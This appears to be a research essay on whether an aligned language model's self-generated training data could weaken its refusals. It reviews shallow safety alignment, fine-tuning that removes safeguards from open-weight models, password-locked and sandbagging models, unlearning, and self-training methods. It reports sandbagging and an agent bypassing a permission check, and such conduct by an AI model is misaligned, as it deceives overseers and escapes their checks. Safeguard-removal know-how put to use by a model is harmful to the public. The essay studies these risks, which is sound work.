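# Can an aligned language model supply the training data that removes its own safeguards?

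## What would have to be true for a model to undo its own safeguards?

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. It works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to each token that could come next. To write an answer, it draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it and repeats the process. The model computes the probabilities using numbers called weights, which training adjusts. Current systems have billions of them. Companies that offer these models as assistants train them to decline certain requests, such as those for help with a weapon. A reply that declines a request is called a refusal. Refusals are one kind of safeguard, which is anything that stops a model from giving harmful help.

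Because refusals come from training, more training can change them. Models now write well enough that developers use their text as training data. Anthropic trained its assistant Claude Fable 5.1 partly on "synthetic data generated by other models", according to the *System Card* (2026) for that release. In self-training, a model learns from data it generated itself. The question is whether such data could weaken the model's refusals, deliberately or by accident.

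### Where refusals come from

In pretraining, the first stage of training, the developer runs the model over an enormous body of text, much of it from the internet, and adjusts the weights to make each actual next token more probable. The model learns grammar, chemistry, programming and much else, and nothing in the procedure separates harmful uses of that knowledge from helpful ones. The result is called a base model, and it often complies with harmful requests. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) tested base and safety-trained versions of two small open models on 330 harmful instructions, with GPT-4 judging the replies. The base version of Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers 68.6% of the time, and the safety-trained version never did. For Gemma-7B the figures were 85.4% and 2.1%.

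What makes the difference is post-training, the work that developers do after pretraining. Its simplest form is supervised fine-tuning, further training on a smaller set of prompts paired with the answers the developer wants. If $x$ is a prompt and the answer consists of the tokens $a_1, a_2, \dots, a_n$, the model gives the whole answer the probability

$$P(a_1 \mid x) \cdot P(a_2 \mid x, a_1) \cdots P(a_n \mid x, a_1, \dots, a_{n-1}),$$

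with one factor for each token, given the prompt and the tokens before it. Fine-tuning moves the weights so that this product goes up for the answers in the set. When the set pairs harmful requests with polite refusals, refusals become more probable, and to some extent they do so for requests that the set never included.

Learning from preferences requires only a judgement about which of two answers is better, not an example of a good answer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people make many such comparisons and a second model learns to predict their choices. The language model is then trained to give answers that the second model scores highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the second model and adjusts the language model's weights directly from the pairs. If the raters prefer a refusal to competent instructions for doing harm, this training, too, makes refusals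 more likely. Qi and colleagues describe current safety training as typically a mixture of these preference methods and supervised fine-tuning. The resulting responses can be quite stereotyped. In their tests, the safety-trained Llama model opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of cases.

RLHF is one form of reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers, something scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. The scores need not reflect human preferences, and developers now do much of this training with automatic checks, such as whether code passes its tests. These tests check whether the code works but not whether the model should have written it.

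In *Large Language Model Post-Training*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) sort post-training methods by where the training text comes from. In reinforcement learning, a "policy" is whatever chooses the next action, which here is the next token. Off-policy learning uses text from outside the current model, which can be human demonstrations, a stronger model's output, or saved answers from an earlier version of the same model. On-policy learning uses answers freshly sampled from the current model, together with feedback on them. Most supervised fine-tuning is off-policy, and RLHF is usually on-policy.

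Self-training can be on-policy or off-policy. If a model writes a large batch of examples and then trains on it for a while, the data are on-policy only at the start, because training soon changes the weights that produced them. The distinction matters because off-policy data can show a model behaviour it would not reliably produce, whereas training on on-policy data mostly adjusts what it already does. On-policy training may also disrupt existing behaviour less. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) reports that on-policy methods are more robust to forgetting than supervised fine-tuning, so there is no reason to assume from the outset that a model's own data will damage its safeguards.

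### Safeguards in the weights and safeguards around the model

Retraining a model can change the refusals it has learned, which are stored in its weights, but not the safeguards outside the model. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), developers who keep their weights private often rely on both kinds of safeguard and also enforce their usage rules.

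Anthropic's current products are a clear example of these layers. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that Claude Fable and Claude Mythos are the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards. Anthropic relaxes some of these safeguards in Mythos, which organizations can use if they apply and are approved. In the June version, the outer safeguards were classifiers that automatically detected risky topics. When a cybersecurity classifier fired, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, took over the reply, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5. Fable 5 therefore performed about as well as Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tests, although the underlying model could do far more.

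Relaxing those detectors leaves the learned refusals in place. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 refused malicious coding and computer-use requests about as often as recent Claude models. The company also keeps a "helpful-only" version for testing, which has neither kind of safeguard.

Self-training can directly change only the safeguards trained into the model. If a hosted model's refusals eroded, its external classifiers would still be in place unless the person retraining it also controlled the system around it. With an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, that person does control it. Users can trivially disable external filters and alter the model at will, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026).

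### Who can retrain a model

Developers routinely train models on their own outputs. They hold every intermediate version of the model, including any without refusals, and choose the data and the tests. If self-training accidentally harms refusals, a developer's own training runs are an obvious place for it to happen, though someone is also most likely to measure it there.

Customers of a fine-tuning service can retrain a model without having its weights. They send data to the provider, which runs the training and gives them access to the result. According to its *Deprecations* page, OpenAI is phasing out self-serve fine-tuning. The service closed on May 7, 2026 to organizations that were new to it, and on July 2 to those that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. Active customers can't start new training jobs from January 6, 2027, but they can keep using the models they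 have already tuned until OpenAI retires the base models.

Other providers still sell the service. Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* covers several of Google's own models. AWS also offers reinforcement learning, and its *Amazon Bedrock reinforcement fine-tuning adds support for open-weight models with OpenAI-compatible APIs* (2026) extends this to one open-weight model from the Qwen family and one from OpenAI. The model trains on its own answers, and AWS customers can supply their own grading rule to decide which answers count as good.

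Anyone with enough hardware can retrain an open-weight model without the developer's knowledge. How far the best of these models lag behind the best closed models depends on the measure. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the lag at about one year, on an index that combines 39 benchmarks, while the Singapore Consensus puts it at only several months. People already remove safeguards from these models on purpose. The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) refers to numerous open-weight models fine-tuned to perform harmful tasks or to disable safeguards.

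So it is settled that retraining can remove refusals, at least when the training data contain harmful examples from some outside source. What remains open is whether the aligned model itself could be the source. ("Aligned" here means only that a developer has trained the model to be helpful and to refuse harmful requests. It implies nothing about deeper values.)

### Five conditions

For a model's own output to undo its refusals by the direct route, five things have to hold.

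1. **The capability survives safety training.** If that training erased the underlying knowledge, there would be nothing to bring back. Researchers speak of a latent capability when a model can do something that it does not show in ordinary use, and of elicitation when somebody brings it out, by prompting or by further training. Knowledge that never went in is a different matter. The Singapore Consensus cites a 2025 experiment in which filtering biohazard-related text out of the pretraining data made a model over ten times more resistant to acquiring that capability through fine-tuning than safety methods applied after pretraining.

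2. **The model sometimes expresses it.** Self-training runs on what a model writes, and a capability that never reaches the page contributes nothing. The relevant quantity is coverage, meaning how much probability the model already gives to the kind of answer in question.

3. **Something selects those outputs.** Between generation and training there is nearly always a filter, which may be a rule, a person or another model, and it decides which examples to keep. It need not aim at harm. Gong, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI*, give the example of an evaluator that rewards a coding agent for finishing its task and overlooks that the agent bypassed a permission check on the way.

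4. **Training on them shifts behaviour.** A few stray answers among many thousands of ordinary ones may leave no trace. They may also generalize well beyond the requests that produced them. Only a test on fresh requests can tell the two outcomes apart.

5. **The result still works.** Retraining can blunt a model's skills along with its refusals, and a model that agrees to everything and does it badly is a smaller worry. Competence also has a ceiling in what the model knew to begin with. When OpenAI deliberately fine-tuned its gpt-oss open-weight models for harm, the company reported that they did not reach its high capability thresholds, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* recounts.

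These conditions need separate evidence. A clever prompt that gets a forbidden answer out of a model is good evidence for the first condition and, in that one setting, for the second. It doesn't show what an ordinary filter would keep or what training on the answer would do.

### The circularity puzzle

The second and third conditions form an awkward loop. If a model refuses every harmful request, the data will contain only refusals, however many answers one samples, and training on them will yield a model that refuses. The data can contain something else only if the model has already answered a request it should have declined, which means its safeguards had partly failed before any training began. Self-training therefore seems either unable to remove the safeguards or unnecessary for removing them.

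A line of arithmetic makes this exact. Let $p$ be the share of a model's answers to harmful requests that are not refusals. Suppose the filter keeps such answers with probability $a$ and keeps refusals with probability $b$. Their share of the training data is then

$$p' = \frac{pa}{pa + (1-p)b}.$$

If $p$ is zero, $p'$ is also zero, unless the filter discards every refusal and leaves the dataset empty. If $p$ is above zero, the filter determines whether the share rises or falls. A filter that favours refusals ($b$ greater than $a$) lowers it, while one that is ten times more likely to keep the other answers raises it from one in a thousand to roughly one in a hundred. The fourth condition is separate because the retrained model may not reproduce the share in its data.

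Qi and colleagues noticed a related effect that limits safety training. RLHF scores answers that the model itself produces. Once a model has learned to open with a refusal, it almost never starts a harmful answer, so training can almost never penalize one. The same lack of harmful samples makes self-training seem unable to remove the model's safeguards.

The puzzle's force depends on the model refusing every harmful request, which no one can observe. The safety-trained Llama model gave no harmful answers to 330 instructions. Even if those had been a random sample of all harmful requests, which they were not, that result would be compatible at 95% confidence with a true harmful-answer rate of about 0.9%. In another experiment in the same paper, the same model had a starting rate of 1.5%. A model's refusal rate also depends on its setting. Anthropic found that the safety instructions it puts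 before conversations on its website improved Mythos 5.1's handling of harmful requests without changing its weights.

"Partly failed" is equally vague. It covers a model whose safeguards fail once in ten thousand requests, which few people would call broken, and one whose safeguards fail on every other request. The useful question is therefore how rare failures can be and still matter, and how strong a filter it takes to make them matter.

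The answer also depends on which outputs count as the model's own. If a developer trained an aligned model on text from a helpful-only version of it, the loss of safeguards would no longer be puzzling or very interesting, because the harmful content would have come from a model without safeguards. That would be closer to distillation, in which one model learns to imitate another.

### Deliberate removal, accidental loss and drift

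Three situations fit the description of a model undoing its own safeguards, and the evidence for one seldom carries over to the others.

In deliberate removal, someone wants the refusals gone and filters the training data accordingly. The circularity puzzle is hardest in this case, because that person has to get something other than refusals from a model that refuses. Anyone free to retrain a model can usually use other people's data too, so a demonstration that self-generated data work would have to show that they add something to what is already possible.

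A model can lose its safeguards by accident during ordinary self-training meant to improve its coding or planning. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested models trained this way. In one method, a single model alternates between inventing coding tasks and solving them. Scores on safety tests fell for every model trained on self-generated data. Some of the models started as base models, though, so part of the decline was not a loss of trained refusals.

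This case can also avoid the puzzle. The training data may contain only code and nothing harmful, and refusals may fade because learning something else changed the weights that supported them. The second and third conditions then no longer need to hold, and forgetting takes the role that selection has in the direct route. Refusals can also fall without forgetting, when a model's context changes. Shao and colleagues also found that a coding agent's refusal rate fell from 99.4% to 54.4% after it had accumulated notes on its past work. Its weights had not changed, so this was not self-training.

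Drift may occur over many generations, when each round starts from the model the previous round produced. Gong and colleagues describe it in evolutionary terms. Candidate updates supply variation, an evaluator selects among them, and whatever persists in weights or stored skills passes to the next version. Changes too small to notice in one round can add up, and the evaluator may also change and apply a different standard in later rounds.

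To detect drift they propose holding the measuring instruments still. If $r(S_t)$ is the measured risk of the system after round $t$, then

$$\Delta r_t = r(S_{t+1}) - r(S_t)$$

is informative only when the same evaluator and the same test conditions stand behind both terms. A positive value shows that measured risk rose in that round; it does not establish that the update caused the rise. Gong and colleagues also keep safety loss apart from model collapse, the loss of rare content, variety or accuracy when models train repeatedly on model-written text. Collapse can make a model worse at its job without breaking any safety constraint, so falling quality in a long self-training run is not in itself evidence that refusals are going too.

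## Does safety training remove a capability or only the willingness to use it?

The first of the five conditions fails if safety training erases what a model learned about harmful subjects, and holds if the training only makes the model unlikely to produce that material. "Willingness" here means the probability a model gives to an answer it is able to produce. To find out which happens, some researchers compare a safety-trained model with its base version, token by token. Others deliberately hide a skill in a model and test how easily further training restores it.

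### Where safety training changes a model

The probability of a reply is a product with one factor for each token, so training can make a harmful reply very improbable by shrinking a single factor. Qi and colleagues describe the extreme case. Let $h$ be a harmful answer to the request $x$, and let $h_1$ be its first token. Then

$$P(h \mid x) = P(h_1 \mid x) \cdot P(h_{>1} \mid x, h_1).$$

If training reduces the first factor to zero, the product is zero even if the second factor stays at 1. The model then never gives the answer, but its predictions about how the answer would continue are unchanged. Qi and colleagues call safety training shallow when it changes a model's probabilities mainly over the first few tokens of the reply.

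To find out whether real models look like this, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. At position $t$ of a text $y$, it is

$$D_t = \sum_{v} P_{\text{aligned}}(v \mid x, y_{<t}) \, \log \frac{P_{\text{aligned}}(v \mid x, y_{<t})}{P_{\text{base}}(v \mid x, y_{<t})},$$

where the sum runs over every token $v$ in the vocabulary and $y_{<t}$ is the text so far. The value is zero when the two models make identical predictions. It is large when the aligned model favours tokens that the base model thought unlikely. Suppose, for simplicity, that only two openings exist, and that the base model gives the refusing one 10% while the aligned model gives it 99%. The divergence is then about 2.2. If the models give some later token 55% and 60%, it is about 0.005.

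Qi and colleagues paired each of 330 harmful instructions with a harmful answer that another model had written, then ran the base and safety-trained versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B over the same text. In both families, the two versions' next-token predictions diverged much more over the first few tokens than later in the answer, where they were similar.

They also tested whether a refusing opening is enough by itself to make a model refuse. Safety-trained Gemma's refusals were as stereotyped as Llama's, opening with "I am unable" in 96.7% of cases. They gave stock openings like this to the base models and let them write the rest. Base Llama's rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 14.4% when the reply began "I apologize", and to 2.1% when it began "I apologize, but I cannot". For base Gemma the rate fell from 85.4% to 14.1% and 1.0%. Text in which somebody declines and then does not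 help is common, and the base models have already learned this pattern in pretraining.

The refusal test shows that changing the opening of a reply would be enough to produce safe behaviour on these requests, but only the divergence measurement suggests that training did little more than that. KL divergence, however, counts changes in style as well as changes in safety. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, found the same declining pattern in Llama-3.1-8B, from about 1.8 at the start of the reply to about 0.5 further on. Most of the tokens that the base model still favoured more than the aligned model did were punctuation, formatting marks and common words. Some of the divergence, both early and late in the reply, may therefore reflect style rather than safety.

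### Why training settles for the opening

Ordinary safety training only trains a model to begin its answer safely. In supervised fine-tuning, people write the example refusals, and they wouldn't naturally write an answer that starts giving harmful instructions and then stops to decline. RLHF has the similar gap described earlier, with too few harmful openings to penalize. Preference data may also focus training on the opening, since *Shallow Preference Signals*, by Qi, Qiu and colleagues, reports that what distinguishes the preferred answer is often concentrated in its early tokens.

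The size of fine-tuning's updates supports the same conclusion. When fine-tuning raises the probability $p$ of a token in a training example, the gradient on that token's score is proportional to $1-p$, so a token the model already expects teaches it very little. Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, measured these probabilities for the base versions of Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on 256 harmful instructions, each paired with a written refusal. The probability of the refusal's next token rose sharply after the first few positions and then levelled off. The base model can therefore continue a refusal without safety training, which mostly has to teach it to start one.

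Lyu and colleagues prove a theorem to this effect, but it assumes that the later probabilities come arbitrarily close to 1. They consider values around one half already high for open-ended text, where many wordings work equally well, and present their measurements as support for a weaker version of the assumption. Training still has a real effect on a token with probability one half, so I would read the theorem's "nothing" as "little", which fits the measured divergences.

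Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, proves that gradient-based alignment, which all the methods described so far use, concentrates its training signal on the positions where a reply's harmfulness is decided and provides no signal after them. If the first sentence settles whether a reply is harmful, the tenth sentence gets no correction. Bach and colleagues offer a different explanation, in which the signal weakens with position itself, partly because early tokens influence everything after them. The two accounts agree about replies whose harmfulness is settled at the start. They should differ on replies whose harmfulness becomes clear only late, where Young's account allows a late signal and a pure position effect does not. On either account, more training of the same kind would not be expected to reach much deeper into a reply, so the training itself has to change.

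### Training that reaches further into the reply

Qi and colleagues tried one such change by further training the already aligned Llama model on examples in which a reply starts with harmful content and then turns into a refusal. They mixed in ordinary requests to keep the model useful. After this training, the model diverged much more from the base model over the later tokens of harmful answers. Its win rate against a reference model on a standard comparison of helpfulness fell only slightly, from 51.8% to 49.5%.

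Deeper safety training only partly helps a model stop once a harmful answer is well under way. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) tested whether models would still refuse 500 tokens into such an answer. Across four sets of harmful requests, an ordinary safety-trained Gemma-2-9B refused between 0% and 1.3% of the time. A version with the deeper training refused 47.0% to 61.3% of the time, and its rate declined as the answer got longer. Newer open models, including OpenAI's gpt-oss, also had most of their protection at the start of an answer. The 2024 diagnosis therefore still held a year later, at least for open models.

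A more recent method makes safety training go deeper without such hand-made recoveries. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) kept the standard direct preference optimization objective but changed the order of the training examples. They ranked pairs of safe and unsafe answers by how strongly the untrained model already favoured the safe one, then trained in three stages from easy to hard. The model produced by each stage served as the reference model for the next. They started with versions of LLaMA-3-8B, Qwen3-8B and Yi-1.5-9B that had no working refusals, so that any safety they measured afterwards came from their own training.

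Their measure of depth is simpler than a KL divergence. For each token $y_t$ of an unsafe answer they computed

$$\delta(t) = \log P_{\text{unaligned}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log P_{\text{aligned}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

which is positive when training has made that token less probable. Over positions 20 to 100, the average across the three models was 3.3 after standard training and 9.0 after staged training. With natural logarithms, which are usual in this field, 3.3 means that a typical token became about 27 times less probable, and 9.0 means about 8,000 times. The behaviour improved as well. On three sets of harmful requests unlike the training data, the average rate of harmful answers fell from 23.5% to 9.9%, and scores on two general benchmarks moved by about three points at most.

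The 3.3 deserves as much attention as the 9.0, because it means the standard method produced a 27-fold suppression even deep in the reply. One reason may be that direct preference optimization lowers the probability of whole rejected answers, and the 200 unsafe answers in this test came from the same collection as the training pairs, though from a part the models had not seen. Kumar and colleagues adjusted only a small set of added weights and left full fine-tuning and much larger models to later work. Shallowness is therefore a matter of degree, and it depends on the training objective and on the text used to measure it.

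Depth in this sense still measures only probabilities. If a model gives each word of a harmful answer one eight-thousandth of its former probability, it may have lost the knowledge behind the words or may have learned to avoid them more thoroughly, and we can't tell which from $\delta(t)$.

### Recognizing harm and answering anyway

Measurements inside the models suggest that safety training teaches a model to avoid using a capability rather than removing it, at least when the capability is recognizing harm. A language model computes lists of numbers, called hidden states, before each prediction. Zhang and colleagues trained a simple linear classifier to tell harmful from harmless conversations using only these states, and it was more than 99.5% accurate in every model family they tried. They read the states at the marker that opens the assistant's turn, which they inserted partway through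 the reply. Classification was consistently less accurate when they used the states at the last word the model had written. Harmful answers became easier to detect as they went on, and the researchers' defence uses this signal to halt them midway. The signal was present even in models distilled from DeepSeek's R1, although those models were poor at refusing.

Reasoning models, which write out a long train of thought before they answer, show an unusual form of the same mismatch. In *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to estimate from a model's hidden states how likely it was to refuse, then tracked this refusal score from the start of the prompt to the end of the thinking. In several models with poor safety records, the score rose to about the level of well-aligned models and stayed there, then fell sharply over the last few tokens before the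 answer, a drop they call the refusal cliff. Qwen3-Thinking and Microsoft's Phi showed little or no cliff, and in some well-aligned models the score rose towards the end.

The classifier alone would be weak evidence. Its examples of refusal came from a collection of harmful requests and its other examples from ordinary chat, so it may partly be detecting the topic. A second experiment helps address this problem. Yin and colleagues traced the drop to a small number of attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. When they disabled those heads in poorly aligned models, the share of harmful answers fell below 10%. The models had kept the ability to refuse, but those heads were overriding it.

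Developers can also put the safeguard in a model's reasoning. *ShallowDefend* (2026) describes a model trained to assess a conversation before committing to a reply. Its predictions differ from those of an unaligned counterpart throughout the assessment, and most around the token that records the decision, so the protection no longer depends on the first few words. But the difference gradually disappears after the decision. Even here, the training seems to govern whether the model answers, more than what it could say.

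### A model that behaves as if it had never learned

All of this concerns models trained to refuse. A harder test is to train a model until it behaves as if it lacks a skill, then check whether the skill is still there. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) did this with small models and harmless skills. Unlearning is training meant to remove a particular skill or body of knowledge. Ideally, nobody could tell the resulting model's outputs from those of a model that never had the skill, and Lee and colleagues directly built models that met this ideal.

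The experiment used two models of the same design, each with 100 million parameters. The reference model learned from a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean. The other, called the oracle, learned only from the same billion tokens of English. Because the oracle had never learned Korean, the best result an unlearning method could achieve was to reproduce it.

Next they trained the reference model to copy the oracle. They adjusted its weights to reduce the KL divergence between its predictions and the oracle's on both English and Korean text, until it was close to zero. The reference model had learned Korean, but it now predicted Korean text as badly as a model that had not. For comparison, they used the same procedure to train a third model, untrained and with random weights, to copy the oracle.

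Finally, they trained all three models on Korean for 500 steps and measured how quickly each learned it. They repeated this at several learning rates (how far each step moves the weights) and examined both the fastest recovery and the individual runs. The former Korean model relearned much faster than the oracle, while the copy that had started from random weights learned at nearly the oracle's pace. A parallel experiment, which aimed to remove multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction, gave the same result.

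The two models behaved almost identically but came from different starting points, and only one had a head start. That head start must lie in the weights, since the outputs no longer contained it. This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to certify that a capability is gone by testing a model's answers. In self-training, a model trains on its own outputs starting from its own weights, as the former Korean model did, and keeps whatever those weights still hold. A new model trained on the same outputs would receive only what the outputs show, so distillation into a new model is a possible defence.

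Fast relearning does not necessarily mean that the model kept the whole skill. It might have kept only part of it, such as general-purpose features for handling Korean script, and rebuilt the rest. This distinction may not matter much for safety, because the risk depends on how little training it takes to recover the skill. The scale of the experiment is a more important limitation. The models were tiny by current standards, and Korean made up half of the reference model's training text, whereas dangerous knowledge is presumably a very small part of a commercial model's. A narrow body of facts may leave a smaller or more fragile trace than a language does. However, the training here pushed the model towards ignorance much more strongly than safety training does. A model can learn to refuse and still predict the forbidden material as well as before. If training a model to copy a truly ignorant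 one did not remove a skill, it would be surprising if training it to refuse did.

### Skills hidden behind a password

Relearning speed is only indirect evidence that a skill remains after training. It would be better to study models known to have a hidden skill. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) built such models in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, training them to do a task well when the prompt contained a password and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. The researchers could measure a model's full ability by using the password, then test how much of that ability a given elicitation method recovered without it. The main tasks were harmless: writing code, solving mathematics problems, explaining bugs, and answering multiple-choice questions.

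On tasks that call for long answers, training on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions required a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a one-letter answer carries so little information. Demonstrations from one area of mathematics also restored performance in the others, and in some tests training on one task unlocked a second task that had been locked with a different password. However, training on a subject that had never been locked was not an effective way to unlock one that had.

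Demonstrations from a mediocre model were less effective. The locked models trained on them outperformed that model but often performed far worse than they did with the password, and adding more examples didn't close the gap. This matters for testing because people may one day have to check models for skills that no human or weaker model can demonstrate well.

The experiments without any demonstrations come closest to the circularity puzzle. Greenblatt and colleagues had a locked model write its own answers, scored them as right or wrong, and trained the model on the results, which is self-training with a filter. On code and bug explanations, this recovered most of the hidden skill as long as the weak model being imitated sometimes succeeded. When the imitated model was very bad at mathematics, progress was slow or absent. When the locked model had learned to produce random tokens, training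 made no progress, even though the model still had the full skill when given the password, so the first condition held but the second, coverage, failed.

Larger models have given similar results. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) had one team build models that sandbagged, or deliberately underperformed on tests, and another team try to detect them. The main models were based on Llama-3.3-70B. Prompting did not reliably restore full performance, but training on one correct demonstration of the test task restored it in every sandbagging model. Training on other tasks did not, and neither did training against refusals, which suggests that withholding a skill and refusing to use it are different inside a network. Some models that were not sandbagging also improved, so a jump in scores does not prove that a model was hiding an ability.

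There are good reasons not to apply these numbers to refusals. The researchers installed the lock themselves, using a simple rule, and often just after training the model to improve the skill being locked, so the skill may have been unusually easy to recover. Greenblatt and colleagues tested part of this concern with toy models of 18 million parameters that learned the lock from the start of training rather than at the end. These needed two to four times as many demonstrations, which was still few. Taylor and colleagues add that skills might be harder to recover from models that underperform because of their own goals. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained to keep a skill but withhold it, which resisted elicitation considerably better than password-locked models, though not indefinitely.

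### How far "suppressed, not removed" is established

The evidence that safety training removes only the willingness to use a capability is strongest for open models of roughly 7 to 9 billion parameters with ordinary refusal training. When researchers compare the base and aligned versions of these models, they find that the aligned version opens its responses differently but otherwise makes largely the same predictions. Results from staged training weaken the claim that the change is confined to the opening, but they give no reason to think that the model has lost knowledge. Locked-model experiments, on models of up to 70 billion parameters, show that a skill can be completely absent from a model's behaviour and return after very little training, although those skills were harmless and the researchers had hidden them.

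There is little direct evidence for the strongest closed models, because measuring divergence requires token probabilities from both the base and safety-trained versions, and outsiders don't have the base version. These models also reason at length, and the refusal cliff shows that reasoning models differ considerably in how recognizing a harmful request leads to refusal. I still expect that safety training usually suppresses their capabilities rather than removing them, since their developers use the same broad families of training and none of the mechanisms described above depends on a model being small. This is an inference that a developer with both versions could test.

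A test like Lee and colleagues' experiment would take a model that refuses and one that never saw the dangerous material, train both on a harmless stand-in for that material, and compare how quickly they learn. The nearest published result is the experiment with filtered pretraining data mentioned earlier. How easily a model's own data could restore a suppressed skill depends on how often the model's answers include the hidden one.

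## How does a model write its own training data?

Supervised fine-tuning needs many example requests and answers. Having people write them is expensive, and the requests they write cluster around tasks that researchers already study. A language model can write both the requests and the answers, because both are just text to predict. *SELF-INSTRUCT* (Wang, Kordi and colleagues, 2022) turned this into a procedure that much later work builds on, and tested it on GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters. GPT-3 is a simple case to start with because it had only been pretrained, so it had no trained refusals to lose.

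### Self-Instruct, step by step

Wang and colleagues, together with their labmates, started a pool of seed tasks by writing 175 by hand, each with an instruction and one worked example. To get new instructions, they repeatedly drew eight instructions from the pool and gave them to GPT-3 as examples to continue. Six came from the human-written tasks and two from tasks GPT-3 had generated earlier, to add variety.

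To complete each training example, GPT-3 also wrote an instance of the new instruction, which consists of an output and, where the task needs it, an input. If the instruction is to sort words alphabetically, the input is a list of words and the output is the sorted list. GPT-3 normally wrote the input first, but on classification tasks this produced inputs that mostly fit one label. When the task was to detect grammatical errors, for example, it mostly wrote grammatical sentences. For these tasks, Wang and colleagues had GPT-3 choose a label first and then write an input to match.

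Next came the filter. A new instruction entered the pool only if its ROUGE-L similarity to every instruction already there was below 0.7. ROUGE-L measures how much wording two texts share. It uses their longest common subsequence, the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. If that series has $L$ words and the texts have $m$ and $n$ words, the usual form of the score is

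$$\text{ROUGE-L} = \frac{2L}{m+n}.$$

"Write a short poem about the sea" and "Write a short story about the sea" have seven words each and share six in the same order, so they score 0.86 and the filter would reject the second. "List three facts about the sea" shares only its last three words with the first instruction, so it scores 0.46 and the filter would keep it. Because the score ignores meaning, the filter would also keep both "Summarize this article" and "Give the main points of the text", which mean nearly the same thing but have no words in common.

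Other rules removed instructions about images or graphs, instructions that were too long or too short, outputs that merely repeated the input, and instances that gave different outputs for the same input. None of these rules checked whether an answer was correct.

The surviving instructions joined the pool, and the cycle repeated until there were 52,445 instructions with 82,439 instances. That was about 300 instructions for every one that people had written. Wang and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-3 on this collection to produce each output from its instruction and input.

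In that last step, GPT-3 learned from data it had written itself, with no better model to learn from. Later descriptions of Self-Instruct sometimes omit this. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) presents the method as a way to train smaller models on a stronger model's text. Many developers did use it that way, but that is distillation, which can give the student knowledge it never had.

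### How data that are nearly half flawed can teach

One member of the team checked a random sample of 200 instructions, with one instance for each. The instruction described a valid task in 92% of cases, the input suited the instruction in 79%, and the output was correct and acceptable in only 58%. All three parts were valid in 54% of cases, with a margin of error of about seven percentage points.

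Training on these data nevertheless raised GPT-3's score from 6.8 to 39.9 on 119 unfamiliar tasks from a collection called Super-NaturalInstructions. Wang and colleagues used ROUGE-L to compare the model's answers with reference answers. InstructGPT-001, an OpenAI model trained with human-written data, scored 40.8.

Wang and colleagues found that GPT-3, which started with a score of 6.8, usually produced irrelevant, repetitive text and failed to stop at the right point. The score therefore does not mean that it lacked the skills for these tasks. It mainly had to learn a format, which was to respond to the instruction with the right kind of answer and then stop. A wrong answer can teach this as well as a right one. An example that gives Sydney as the capital of Australia is false, but it still shows that the reply should be the name of a city and nothing else. Wang and colleagues noted that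 most of the flawed examples had the correct format or were partly right.

Fine-tuning adds up the small adjustments that individual examples make to the weights. Nearly all the examples push towards the same format, while scattered factual errors push in different directions and partly cancel out. Consistent errors do not cancel, which is why the lopsided classification examples needed fixing. A model trained on sentences that are almost all labelled grammatical may simply learn to say "grammatical". What a model learns from its own data therefore depends on how consistent the patterns are as well as whether the answers are correct, and refusals are very consistent because they use stock openings.

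On Super-NaturalInstructions, the improvement from adding more data levelled off after a few hundred instructions, as one would expect if the model mostly needed to learn a format. But on 252 more practical requests, such as writing emails, human ratings kept improving until about 16,000 instructions. Correct content still mattered. When Wang and colleagues had a stronger OpenAI model rewrite the outputs, GPT-3 trained on the new versions did 10% better than GPT-3 trained on its own outputs.

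### Starting from answers that people wrote

If a model's answers are the weakest part of its data, one remedy is to take the answers from people and have the model write only the questions. Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation*, did this with Meta's LLaMA models. They collected 502,133 passages from the web and trained a model on 3,200 human-written examples to predict the instruction from the answer. Given a passage on repotting a houseplant, such a model might write "How do I repot a houseplant?"

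Many passages make poor answers to any question, so a second model, trained on the same 3,200 examples to answer questions, rated every pair on a five-point scale. Li and colleagues trained on the best pairs, used the improved model to rate all the pairs again, and trained once more. The strictest selection in the second round kept 41,821 pairs, about 8% of the total. The final 65-billion-parameter model beat OpenAI's text-davinci-003 in 83.7% of comparisons, with GPT-4 as the judge. Guanaco, a model of the same size trained on 9,000 human-written examples from the same source as the seeds, won 71.8%.

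Without the ratings to select pairs, training did not improve instruction-following, however many pairs Li and colleagues added. In Self-Instruct, training helped even though much of the data was wrong. The difference is probably that this training is supposed to teach a model the format of an answer. GPT-3's examples mostly had the right format even when their content was wrong, whereas a random web passage often does not read like an answer at all.

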